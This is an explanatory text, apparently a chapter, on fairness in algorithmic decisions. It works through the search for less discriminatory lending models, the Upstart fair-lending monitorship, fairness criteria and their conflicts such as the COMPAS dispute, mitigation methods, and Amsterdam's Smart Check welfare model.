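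A deliberate search can reduce disparity more than a random one. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each group, and its most accurate model accepts 300 from group A and 200 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. In each group, 50 of the applicants the model accepts have a 52% chance of repaying, and 50 of those it refuses have a 48% chance. Changing any of these 200 decisions adds 0.04 expected mistakes. If the lender changes 100 of them at random, it can expect four more mistakes, and the gap will usually stay between 17 and 23 points. If it instead refuses the 50 borderline applicants the model accepted from A and accepts the 50 the model refused from B, it can expect the same four mistakes, but the gap disappears.

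*Be Intentional About Fairness!* supports this conclusion with general theory and experiments on three datasets, and gives efficient ways to find the fairest model under certain conditions. But its models may use the protected attribute, as the lender does in this example. A lender that must treat people with the same features alike may not be able to reduce the gap as much.

### How small the gap can get

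If a model is perfect, groups with different repayment rates must have different acceptance rates. In the debt example from the start, 86 of the 100 people in group A would repay, and 78 of the 100 in group B. A lender that could foresee every outcome would accept exactly those people, earning 164,000 with a gap of 8 points. The most it could earn without a gap is 156,000, by refusing eight people from A who would repay. But the actual lender, which sees only debt, earns 60,000, so a firm in its position can't argue that the difference in repayment rates rules out an equally profitable model without a gap.

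Laufer and colleagues prove the general rule. They define a model's utility as TPR − λ · FPR, where TPR is the share accepted among people who would repay, and λ sets how heavily bad loans count. If decisions may include an element of chance, some rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) · (BR₁ − BR₂)

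BR₁ is the higher of the two groups' repayment rates, BR₂ is the lower, and n₁ and n₂ are the corresponding group sizes. There are n₊ people who would repay and n₋ who would default. In the debt example, λ is about 0.88, U* is 0.95, and the lender's utility is only 0.37. Laufer and colleagues found that in real datasets, too, the limit matters only at very high accuracy.

However, the theorem assumes that someone can make each decision knowing the outcome, so it includes rules that no lender could find. If debt is the only feature, the lender can close the gap only by treating applicants with high and low debt alike. The most profitable way to do that is to accept everyone, which earns just 20,000. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that different repayment rates make a gap unavoidable, but it doesn't show that the lender has a practical alternative.

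Laufer and colleagues also prove that the search is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Suppose applicants fall into 60 cells, and the lender must accept or refuse each cell as a whole. Every cell affects both the gap and the profit, and the lender has to find out whether any of about 10¹⁸ possible combinations beats the current model. The proof uses the resemblance between this problem and the subset-sum problem, in which one has to pick numbers from a list that add up to an exact total.

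But they also show that a lender with full information about the population can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap. Computational difficulty is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a larger gap, unless tiny reductions count. A lender's more serious problem is that it has only a sample of the population.

### Confirming the gain on fresh data

The model with the smallest measured gap in a search usually has a larger true gap. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the lender measures each one on a different random sample of 500 people from each group. Chance alone will make the smallest measured gap about 2 points, but that model's gap among new applicants will still be about 10.

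Gillis and colleagues dealt with this by using 60% of each dataset to train the original model, 20% to search for an alternative and 20% to check the result. They measured the gap as the difference between two groups' false negative rates, not their selection rates. The groups are women and men in two of the datasets, and people with and without a "thin file" (little recorded credit history) in the FICO credit data. The table shows how the figures changed when the model found by the search replaced a logistic regression, a common linear model.

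| Dataset | Gap in the search data | Gap in fresh data | False positive rate in fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 13.9 to 3.3 points | 10.2 to 2.3 points | 11.6% to 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3 to 0 points | 6.9 to 4.7 points | 34.4% to 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9 to 0 points | 4.7 to 4.3 points | 1.2% to 1.1% |

The full set of 18 trials also included random forests and changes in lending conditions. The gap shrank on fresh data in 15 trials, which Gillis and colleagues present as evidence that the gains carry over to new cases. But by their published figures, the alternative met the accuracy conditions, with both error rates at or below the original's, in only 2 of the 18. The worst results came from the German data, where the search had only about 200 people and 56 features. A lender that checks only the gap on fresh data could therefore adopt a model that makes far more bad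 loans.

Laufer and colleagues show that measurements on existing data can't by themselves establish that an equally accurate model with less disparity exists. For example, a rule could accept only the people in the old records who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap between groups among the new applicants, but it would be useless for lending. Someone suing the lender could exploit the same weakness less obviously by trying many models until one happened to look better on both sets of data.

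They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how one can reasonably expect it to perform in future. For two models of the same type, results on representative data are a decent guide to future performance. If a complicated neural network beats a simple regression on the same records, the result deserves more suspicion, because the network can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

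### Deciding when to stop

Hays and colleagues treat the search as a stopping problem. Let c be the cost of training one more model, and b the value of reducing the gap by one point. The lender should stop when

b · (expected reduction from one more model) ≤ c

The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. The reduction equals the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. That improvement can't exceed the best gap so far, u, because the gap can't fall below zero. Hays and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of beating the best model after t models (for t of 2 or more) never exceeds

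p(t) = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The lender can therefore stop once b · u · p(t) falls below c. It can check the results after each model before deciding whether to continue, even though this would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The table shows the limits when δ is 0.05 and the best gap so far is 5 points.

| Models trained | Highest chance that the next one is better | Largest expected reduction |
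|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2.2 points |
| 60 | 11% | 0.57 points |
| 450 | 2% | 0.10 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.05 points |

If training a model costs 100 and the lender values a one-point reduction at 1,000, it can stop training new models when the last column reaches 0.1, after about 450 models. The lender can show this calculation to a court or its own compliance staff as a certificate. With finite data, the guarantee also requires assuming that luck contributes at least as much to the measured results of the best-looking models as to those of the models they replace.

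In the experiments, the gains shrank much sooner than the limits suggest. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were already extremely small after fewer than ten. The stopping rule usually led to training tens more models than necessary, and it did worse with logistic regression and the mortgage data. The extra training cost almost nothing, at about $0.00004 per model, but each experiment used a sample of only 3,000 people, while lenders may have millions of records. Larger datasets make training more expensive and probably make the models more alike, and both are reasons to stop sooner.

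The certificate covers only the training procedure the lender chose. If every candidate model learns from the same biased label, the certificate may show that more retraining is pointless even though a better label would help a great deal. Hays and colleagues suggest moving on to other parts of model development at that point. The rule also lets the lender choose b, so a lender that cares little about the gap can stop almost at once. But an outsider can use the point where a lender stopped to estimate how much it valued a smaller gap.

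### When some outcomes are missing

The accuracy comparisons so far don't account for selective labels, which arise because a lender doesn't observe outcomes for the people it refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops tests for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists even when those outcomes are missing.

Sometimes the lender doesn't have to assume anything about those outcomes. Suppose its model refuses a type of applicant that includes 100 members of group B. Before the lender had the model, its managers accepted 60 of these people, and 55 repaid. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, accepting all 100 would have been right 55 times and refusing them all 45 times. Accepting them would therefore improve accuracy for group B and, if fewer of its members currently get loans, could also narrow the gap.

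If only 45 of the 60 had repaid, the total who would repay could be anywhere from 45 to 85, and the records alone wouldn't be enough to decide. The paper extends this reasoning to whole models. When no possible set of missing outcomes can justify the current model, the paper constructs a single alternative that, whatever those outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap.

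The lender can learn more if it assumes that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same recorded features. In the second case, 75% of those accepted repaid, so the lender would expect 75 of the 100 to repay. The paper uses this assumption to estimate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness, and to test statistically whether the current model falls short of them. The assumption fails if the managers relied on unrecorded information, as in the earlier example of permanent jobs. The paper's October 2026 draft describes software and applications to real data as still in development.

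### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented search at a working lender concerns Upstart, an online lending platform whose machine-learning model uses unconventional data, including borrowers' education, to approve and price loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this but agreed to independent monitoring by a law firm. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil-rights organisation, published the agreement, to which it was a party. The firm's tasks included looking for less discriminatory practices that "maintain the Model's predictiveness".

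Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of the firm's four reports, describes the search. The monitor compared approval rates without controlling for creditworthiness, and looked for alternative models whenever a protected group's rate was significantly lower than the comparison group's and less than 90% of it. The rate for Black applicants met both conditions. The monitor found no evidence that any single feature acted as a close proxy for race, so a lender that looked only for proxies would have had no reason to search for an alternative.

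The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's existing features and adjusted the model's settings. It ruled out any alternative that would create a significant new disparity for another protected group. The search found a model that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants and that the monitor considered accurate enough. But Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended using the search method for future updates instead of adopting the alternative it had found.

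The monitor and Upstart could not agree on what counts as equally accurate. The monitor estimated that the average error of Upstart's model was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, on Upstart's confidential scale, and proposed accepting alternatives whose average error fell within that range. Upstart preferred to compare each alternative directly with its model on the same test samples.

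These methods can give different results. Suppose the current model's errors on five samples are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 83, 94, 105, 114 and 124. The current model's average error is 100, with an uncertainty of about 7 points either way. The alternative's average of 104 is within that range, so it passes the monitor's test. But its error is higher on every sample, so it fails Upstart's test.

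Upstart's comparison detects a difference better, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's range is also an imperfect guide to whether it matters, because the range depends on the amount of testing. The monitor estimated that using 15 samples instead of 5 would have cut the range from 10 points to about 5.

A test on later borrowers gives the monitor's position more support. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than the original on borrowers from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from early 2019. This result is only suggestive, because the test used a simplified model and information about the later borrowers had influenced the choice of features. Relman Colfax also notes that Upstart typically wanted an improvement of at least one point before replacing a model. A smaller loss would presumably have mattered little. The parties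 might have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing on an acceptable loss, in money, before the search began.

The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records the impasse. The monitor conceded that a court might adopt Upstart's stricter standard. But it warned that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative, because developers optimise the current model for the same measure they use to compare models. The monitor said elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

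Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations and developed a new search method of its own. However, it planned to use that method to reduce disparities only when a group's approval rate fell below 80% of the comparison group's, and to keep an older method for ratios between 80% and 90%. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

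### Whether the search is worth the effort

Some sceptics object that the search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues quote Richard Pace, who complained in a 2022 blog post that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Their stopping rule provides such a limit for retraining. It does not cover every possible feature, label and type of model, but a lender can limit its search over those and record what it tried.

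Sceptics also doubt that the gains are large enough to matter. The large spreads in the experiments come from small public datasets, and the monitor found that reducing disparity commonly meant losing some accuracy. A lender with millions of records may gain little from changing only the random seed. That is a reason to try other features or train the model directly for a smaller gap, not to skip a first search that takes so little effort. If the search finds nothing, the lender has better evidence for keeping its current model.

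The most serious objection is that a search for a small gap can produce a model that looks good only on the chosen measure. The model may fail on new applicants, as the German results suggest, or shift the disadvantage to a group that nobody measured. A lender could also choose a measure on which no alternative looks better, then claim that no better alternative exists. Fixing the measures in advance, checking every protected group and testing on fresh data reduce these risks. Gillis and colleagues add that a lender should treat the model a search finds as evidence that its own model needs more work, not as a ready replacement.

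## Imposing a fairness constraint and knowing what it requires

A lender that has searched for alternatives and still finds the disparity unacceptable can impose a fairness constraint. The model must then be as accurate as possible while keeping some quantity equal across the groups, exactly or within a tolerance. Researchers have proposed many such constraints, and they require quite different decisions.

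### Four criteria and one loan decision

Let D be 1 if the lender accepts an applicant, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay. (This reverses the coding of the first loan example, so that 1 is always the good result.) Demographic parity requires the lender to accept the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | group A) = P(D = 1 | group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity makes the same demand, but only for people who would repay:

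P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

Equalized odds adds the matching equation for people who would default, with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Calibration within groups is a condition on the score R rather than the decision. For every value r,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, group A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, group B)

The debt lender from the start, which accepts everyone with low debt and refuses everyone with high debt, meets only the last of these.

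| | Group A | Group B | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of all applicants | 80% | 40% | Demographic parity |
| Accepted, of those who would repay | 84% | 46% | Equal opportunity |
| Accepted, of those who would default | 57% | 18% | Equalized odds, with the row above |
| Would repay, of those with low debt | 90% | 90% | Calibration |
| Would repay, of those with high debt | 70% | 70% | Calibration |

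Suppose the lender may treat the groups differently and draw lots among applicants with equal debt. As before, it earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default, and its total profit without a constraint is 60,000. A low-debt loan earns 500 on average and a high-debt loan loses 500. To reach demographic parity, the lender can refuse 40 low-debt applicants from A, accept 40 high-debt applicants from B, or do some of each. Every mixture leaves a profit of 40,000. The cheapest way to reach equal opportunity is to refuse about 36 low-debt applicants from A, which leaves about 42,100 and doesn't get anyone else from B accepted. Equalized odds leaves about 40,800, and the lender would accept 74% of A's low-debt applicants, all of B's, and 30% of B's high-debt applicants.

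So a lender can satisfy a fairness criterion by making one group worse off without helping the other. If it wants to help B, it has to add a separate condition, such as a minimum acceptance rate for each group.

Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which can happen without malice when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, if repayment rates differ between the groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow a perfect predictor, so a lender gives up less profit as its predictions improve, and it has a reason to collect better data on the people it predicts badly.

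Calibration has the opposite weakness of being easy to satisfy. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and so scores people on their neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races in the same neighbourhood default at about the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy people in risky areas.

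### The most accurate rule with equal acceptance rates

Let p be an applicant's probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows. Accepting the applicant is correct with probability p, and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p. Accepting rather than refusing therefore adds 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions, so a lender that cares only about accuracy accepts anyone with p above 1/2.

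Now put a price λ on the difference between A's acceptance rate and B's. If A makes up a share π_A of all applicants and B a share π_B, accepting a member of A costs λ/π_A, and accepting a member of B earns λ/π_B. (The smaller the group, the more one person moves its rate.) The lender accepts a member of A if 2p − 1 exceeds λ/π_A, and a member of B if 2p − 1 exceeds −λ/π_B. The thresholds are therefore

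group A: p > 1/2 + λ/(2π_A)

group B: p > 1/2 − λ/(2π_B)

and the lender adjusts λ until the two acceptance rates match. No other rule with equal rates can be more accurate. The thresholds maximise accuracy minus λ times the gap, person by person, and when the gap is zero that quantity is simply accuracy. If many applicants have exactly the same p, as in the debt example, the lender may also have to draw lots at the threshold. With unequal costs, 1/2 gives way to the break-even probability, and the argument is otherwise the same.

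Suppose two groups are the same size. Repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A, and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. With a single threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B and is right 71.3% of the time. Equal acceptance rates require λ = 0.1, which puts the thresholds at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The lender then accepts half of each group and is right 70% of the time.

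If B were only a fifth of the applicants, the thresholds would be 0.54 and 0.34. Most of the adjustment would then fall on B's threshold, because changing the decisions about a few people in a small group changes that group's rate a lot.

Equal opportunity also leads to two thresholds, but they are closer together. In the example with equal groups, they are about 0.56 and 0.43. The lender accepts 71% of the people in each group who would repay, selection rates still differ by about 8 points, and accuracy is 70.7%. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because one threshold per group usually cannot match two rates at once. Hardt and colleagues solve this by letting the lender choose at random between thresholds.

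*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) showed that separate thresholds remain the best policy when the lender wants only to reduce the gap, not close it. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the result to a much wider class of criteria, including ones based on the welfare of the worst-off group. They compared all possible decision rules and found that those with the best combinations of fairness and performance always apply group-specific thresholds to the probability of success, whatever technique the developer used.

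Under some fairness criteria, though, the threshold is an upper limit, and the lender prefers applicants who are less likely to repay. This can happen when accepted borrowers must repay at the same rate in both groups. If group A's borrowers repay more often, the lender can equalize the rates by rejecting A's safest applicants. Someone who saw only the equal rates would not know the lender had done this.

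### When the lender may not use the protected attribute

In many settings the law restricts separate thresholds by race or sex, so developers often use S in training and withhold it from the finished model. The lender then no longer knows which price applies to an applicant and has to use the expected one. It accepts if

p(x) > 1/2 + (λ/2) · [P(A | x)/π_A − P(B | x)/π_B]

The term in brackets is positive for people whose features suggest that they belong to A and negative for people whose features suggest that they belong to B. Training under the constraint therefore favors models that use features to predict each applicant's group, even if those features have nothing to do with repayment.

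Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived an equivalent formula and turned it into a method. A developer trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict S, then combines their scores. The developer can change λ without retraining either model. Auditors use the same kind of model as the second one to find out how much the features reveal about S.

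Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the west of the city, the rest live in the east, and address is otherwise unrelated to repayment.

| Rule | Threshold for p | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5 for everyone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 71.3% |
| Equal rates, using S | 0.6 in A, 0.4 in B | 50% | 50% | 70.0% |
| Equal rates, without S | 0.67 in the west, 0.33 in the east | 50% | 50% | 67.8% |

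Withholding S nearly triples the loss of accuracy. It also shifts the burden to people whose address does not match their group. About 4% of group B live in the west and have a repayment probability between 0.5 and 0.67. The unconstrained lender accepted them, but the constrained lender refuses them, even though the constraint is meant to help their group. An equal share of group A lives in the east, has a repayment probability below 0.5, and now gets loans.

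Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. On average, the women had less experience and longer hair than the men. A standard method equalised hiring rates without taking anyone's sex as an input, by favouring candidates with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years' experience and hired some less experienced men with long hair.

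They then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The features revealed little about sex, since a model ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time. Even so, 43 applicants lost their places when the constraint was applied, and five of them were women. Separate thresholds gave a slightly smaller disparity at the same accuracy. They could almost remove the disparity with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy, whereas the blind method could not reduce it that far however much accuracy was lost.

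*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. In admissions of this kind, a blind method reaches parity by favouring sub-fields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who applies to work in machine learning is then worse off because she chose a field with few women.

A model can apply a separate threshold to each group without receiving S if the other features reveal the group. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a training method that did so.

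### When the constraint costs nothing

A constraint does not reduce accuracy when a model that meets it is tied for the most accurate, and λ is then zero. For the lender with two equally risky cells of applicants, drawing 50 names from each cell equalised the acceptance rates without lowering expected profit. Menon and Williamson describe another case, in which the features that predict the outcome carry little information about group membership. The best unconstrained model then already has a small gap between the groups, so a constraint that allows a gap of that size changes nothing.

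Beyond that point, accuracy falls slowly at first, because the lender starts by changing decisions for people whose probability is close to one half. In the example with evenly spread probabilities and S in use, closing half the gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and closing all of it lowers accuracy by 1.25. The loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap. A lender unwilling to accept the loss from full equality may therefore still be able to close much of the gap with little loss of accuracy.

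These calculations assume that the lender already has the best possible predictions. A real model's predictions are worse, so a constrained model may be more accurate than the current one simply because it has been retrained.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, so a positive prediction now counts against the defendant. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

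In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N · p · (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the N · (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

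| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2017. Its conclusion holds unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool is never wrong when it flags someone.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Suppose that in both groups, a share r of the people with a score of r reoffend. Each group's average score then equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of those who don't, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then p = p · a + (1 − p) · b, which rearranges to b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal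 unless prediction is perfect, with a = 1 and b = 0.

Both proofs grew out of a dispute about the COMPAS risk tool. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants, and argued that it was biased against Black people. Its developers replied that these were the wrong measures, because a judge who reads the score needs to know how often flagged defendants reoffend, and those rates were similar across races. Both descriptions of the data were correct. Recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, so no fallible tool could have satisfied both sides.

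A court cannot use the arithmetic alone to decide which measure to prefer, and the arithmetic takes the recorded base rates as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, label bias accounts for part of the difference in p. Corbett-Davies and Goel think people have made too much of the theorems. They regard the criteria as poor measures of fairness, so they think it matters little that one cannot satisfy several of them at once.

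The conflict rules out perfect equality on every measure, but narrowing one gap does not have to widen another. If the court found a better tool, with a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4.3%. The gap would fall from 17 points to less than 6, and the other measures would stay equal.

### Changing the data, the output or the training

A developer can intervene before, during or after training. The simplest change to the data is reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted records. In the debt example, 86 of 100 people in A and 78 of 100 in B repay, or 82% overall. The developer gives A's repayers a weight of 82/86 and A's defaulters 18/14, and gives B's repayers 82/78 and B's defaulters 18/22. In the weighted records, both groups default 18% of the time.

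When the lender retrains its model on the weighted records, however, its decisions stay the same. The default score for low debt moves from 10% to 11.3%, and the score for high debt from 30% to 28.1%, but the threshold of 20% still lies between them, so the gap stays at 40 points. Relabelling is a cruder method, in which the developer trains a first model, changes the recorded outcomes of people near its threshold until the groups match, and trains again.

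Changing the output means adjusting the decisions of an unchanged model, with separate thresholds or lotteries. Hardt and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no model and two groups, the best adjustment for equalized odds is defined by four probabilities. These are the chances of final acceptance, in each group, for people the model accepts and for people it refuses. The developer needs no access to the training process, but the lender must know every applicant's group when it decides.

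The third option is to build the constraint into training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this with almost any learning algorithm by turning the constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. The steps for demographic parity are as follows.

1. Give each past applicant two costs. Refusing someone costs 1 if they repaid, and accepting someone costs 1 if they defaulted.
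2. Train a model that minimises the total cost. The learning algorithm needs to know nothing about groups or fairness.
3. Compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. If a group's rate is too high by more than the tolerance, add a charge to the cost of accepting its members. If it is too low, give a discount. The adjustments grow quickly while a violation persists, up to a fixed cap.
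4. Train again with the new costs, and keep all the models so far.
5. Stop when the average of the models and the average of the charges are in balance, meaning that changing either one alone would bring almost no improvement.

The result is a collection of models, and the lender draws one at random for each applicant. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the charge settles at 0.2 for group A and the discount at 0.2 for group B. Accepting a member of A then has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.2, against p for refusing. The loss from accepting is lower when p is above 0.6, which is the threshold derived earlier.

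Developers who dislike random decisions can use a simpler version of the method. With two groups, the penalty on one determines the reward for the other, so a developer can train one model for each of a range of penalties and pick the best. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, notes that in one widely used toolkit the final difference between two groups can be twice the tolerance the developer sets. A lender that enters 5 points, for example, may get a gap of 10. This happens because the method compares each group with the average, and one group can be above it while the other is below.

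The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the violation on new applicants is close to the tolerance, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size. A group with 100 records can therefore have ten times the error of one with 10,000.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the approaches on data about income, reoffending, law students and Dutch workers. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity, as in the debt example. Adjusting the output removed the disparity, but sometimes reduced accuracy more than their own method did. Their method matched or beat the others throughout, and needs S only in training. In these tests, however, every model received S as a feature, to make the comparison fair. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when the lender has to withhold S.

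The method also can't handle criteria such as equal PPV. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* that an acceptance rate is an average over a fixed set of people, while PPV is an average over the people the model selects, so both its numerator and denominator change with the model. They got around this by fixing upper and lower limits for each group's rate, which turns the fraction into a linear condition, and solving the problem for many such limits.

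### Whether constraints leave every group worse off

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the best policy is usually to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and hold everyone to the same threshold. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain people whose risk is above one half, whatever their group. Error rates will then differ between groups whose risk distributions differ, which is the problem of infra-marginality again. To equalise them, the court must release some high-risk people in one group or detain some low-risk people in the other.

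A fairness constraint can hurt both groups. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the people who suffer when a court releases a dangerous defendant tend to live in that defendant's community. A loan can also harm a borrower who defaults. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, demographic parity takes loans away from an eighth of group A, 55% of whom would have repaid, and gives loans to an eighth of group B, 55% of whom will default. If a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps one, the constraint makes both groups worse off on average.

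*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) extends the criticism to criteria that define fairness by cause and effect, such as a rule that race must not influence admission through certain causal paths. Policies that meet these criteria are typically dominated, meaning that another policy would serve one of the decision-maker's aims better without harming the rest. In one example, a college that met such a criterion would have to admit students by age alone, ignoring their test scores.

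One reply is that the loss of accuracy is usually small. Agarwal and colleagues found that most methods could greatly reduce disparity with little effect on accuracy, except on the Dutch data. Celis and colleagues also found that the loss was often small. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reached the same conclusion in 2021 from projects in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing. In these projects, an agency could help only a limited number of people and adjusted its selection to reach each group equally well.

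A small average loss does not fully answer the objection. In the example, accuracy falls by 1.25 points, but the decision changes for one applicant in eight. The loss is small because those applicants were close to the threshold, where either decision matters little to the lender, but losing a loan may matter a great deal to the applicant.

The agencies' cases also differ from lending, though, because nobody is harmed by being selected for one of 100 places in a programme that helps everyone who gets one. Giving more places to B takes them from A, but the argument that both groups lose no longer applies. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that limited resources can justify priority for some groups, as can long-run effects such as a fairer distribution of wealth.

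The other reply is that accuracy on the records may be the wrong measure. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl showed in 2020 that when labels are biased, a fairness constraint can lead to the model that best predicts the real outcome. Suppose two groups of job applicants, A and B, are equal in size and ability. Half of each group are strong candidates, who succeed 80% of the time, and half are weak ones, who succeed 20% of the time. But managers recorded half of B's successes as failures, so B's strong candidates appear to succeed only 40% of the time.

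| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: hire A's strong candidates and nobody from B | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity on the records: hire strong candidates from both groups | 72.5% | 80% |

The constraint appears to lose 5 points but actually gains 15. It works because the managers overlooked strong and weak candidates' successes equally often, so the employer hires the same share, 80%, of group B's real successes as of its recorded ones. It also depends on the groups really being alike. If only 30% of group B were strong candidates, hiring exactly the strong ones would no longer satisfy equal opportunity, and the constraint would push the employer away from the best rule.

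The objection therefore seems strongest where the outcome is well measured and a wrong favourable decision hurts the person who receives it, as when someone gets a loan they cannot repay. It seems weakest where the records understate one group's merits, or where the decision hands out a fixed supply of something good. Before imposing a constraint, a lender can check which case it is in by listing the people who would get a different decision and working out what each would gain or lose. Part of this is easier because, as Wilms and Heitz show, the best available trade-off depends only on how predicted probabilities are distributed in each group. The lender can therefore calculate it before training any constrained model.

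### Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors. It gave journalists unusual access to the model and its results, and they published their findings in 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics.

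The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

To spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, the city judged fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, and the first model failed this test.

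| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly on the first three measures, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. These figures imply that investigators considered about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating, so the measures were bound to conflict. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers did the opposite, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

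The city corrected the model by reweighting past cases. Among those worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and it did the reverse among the rest. On the test data, the difference in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and others, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

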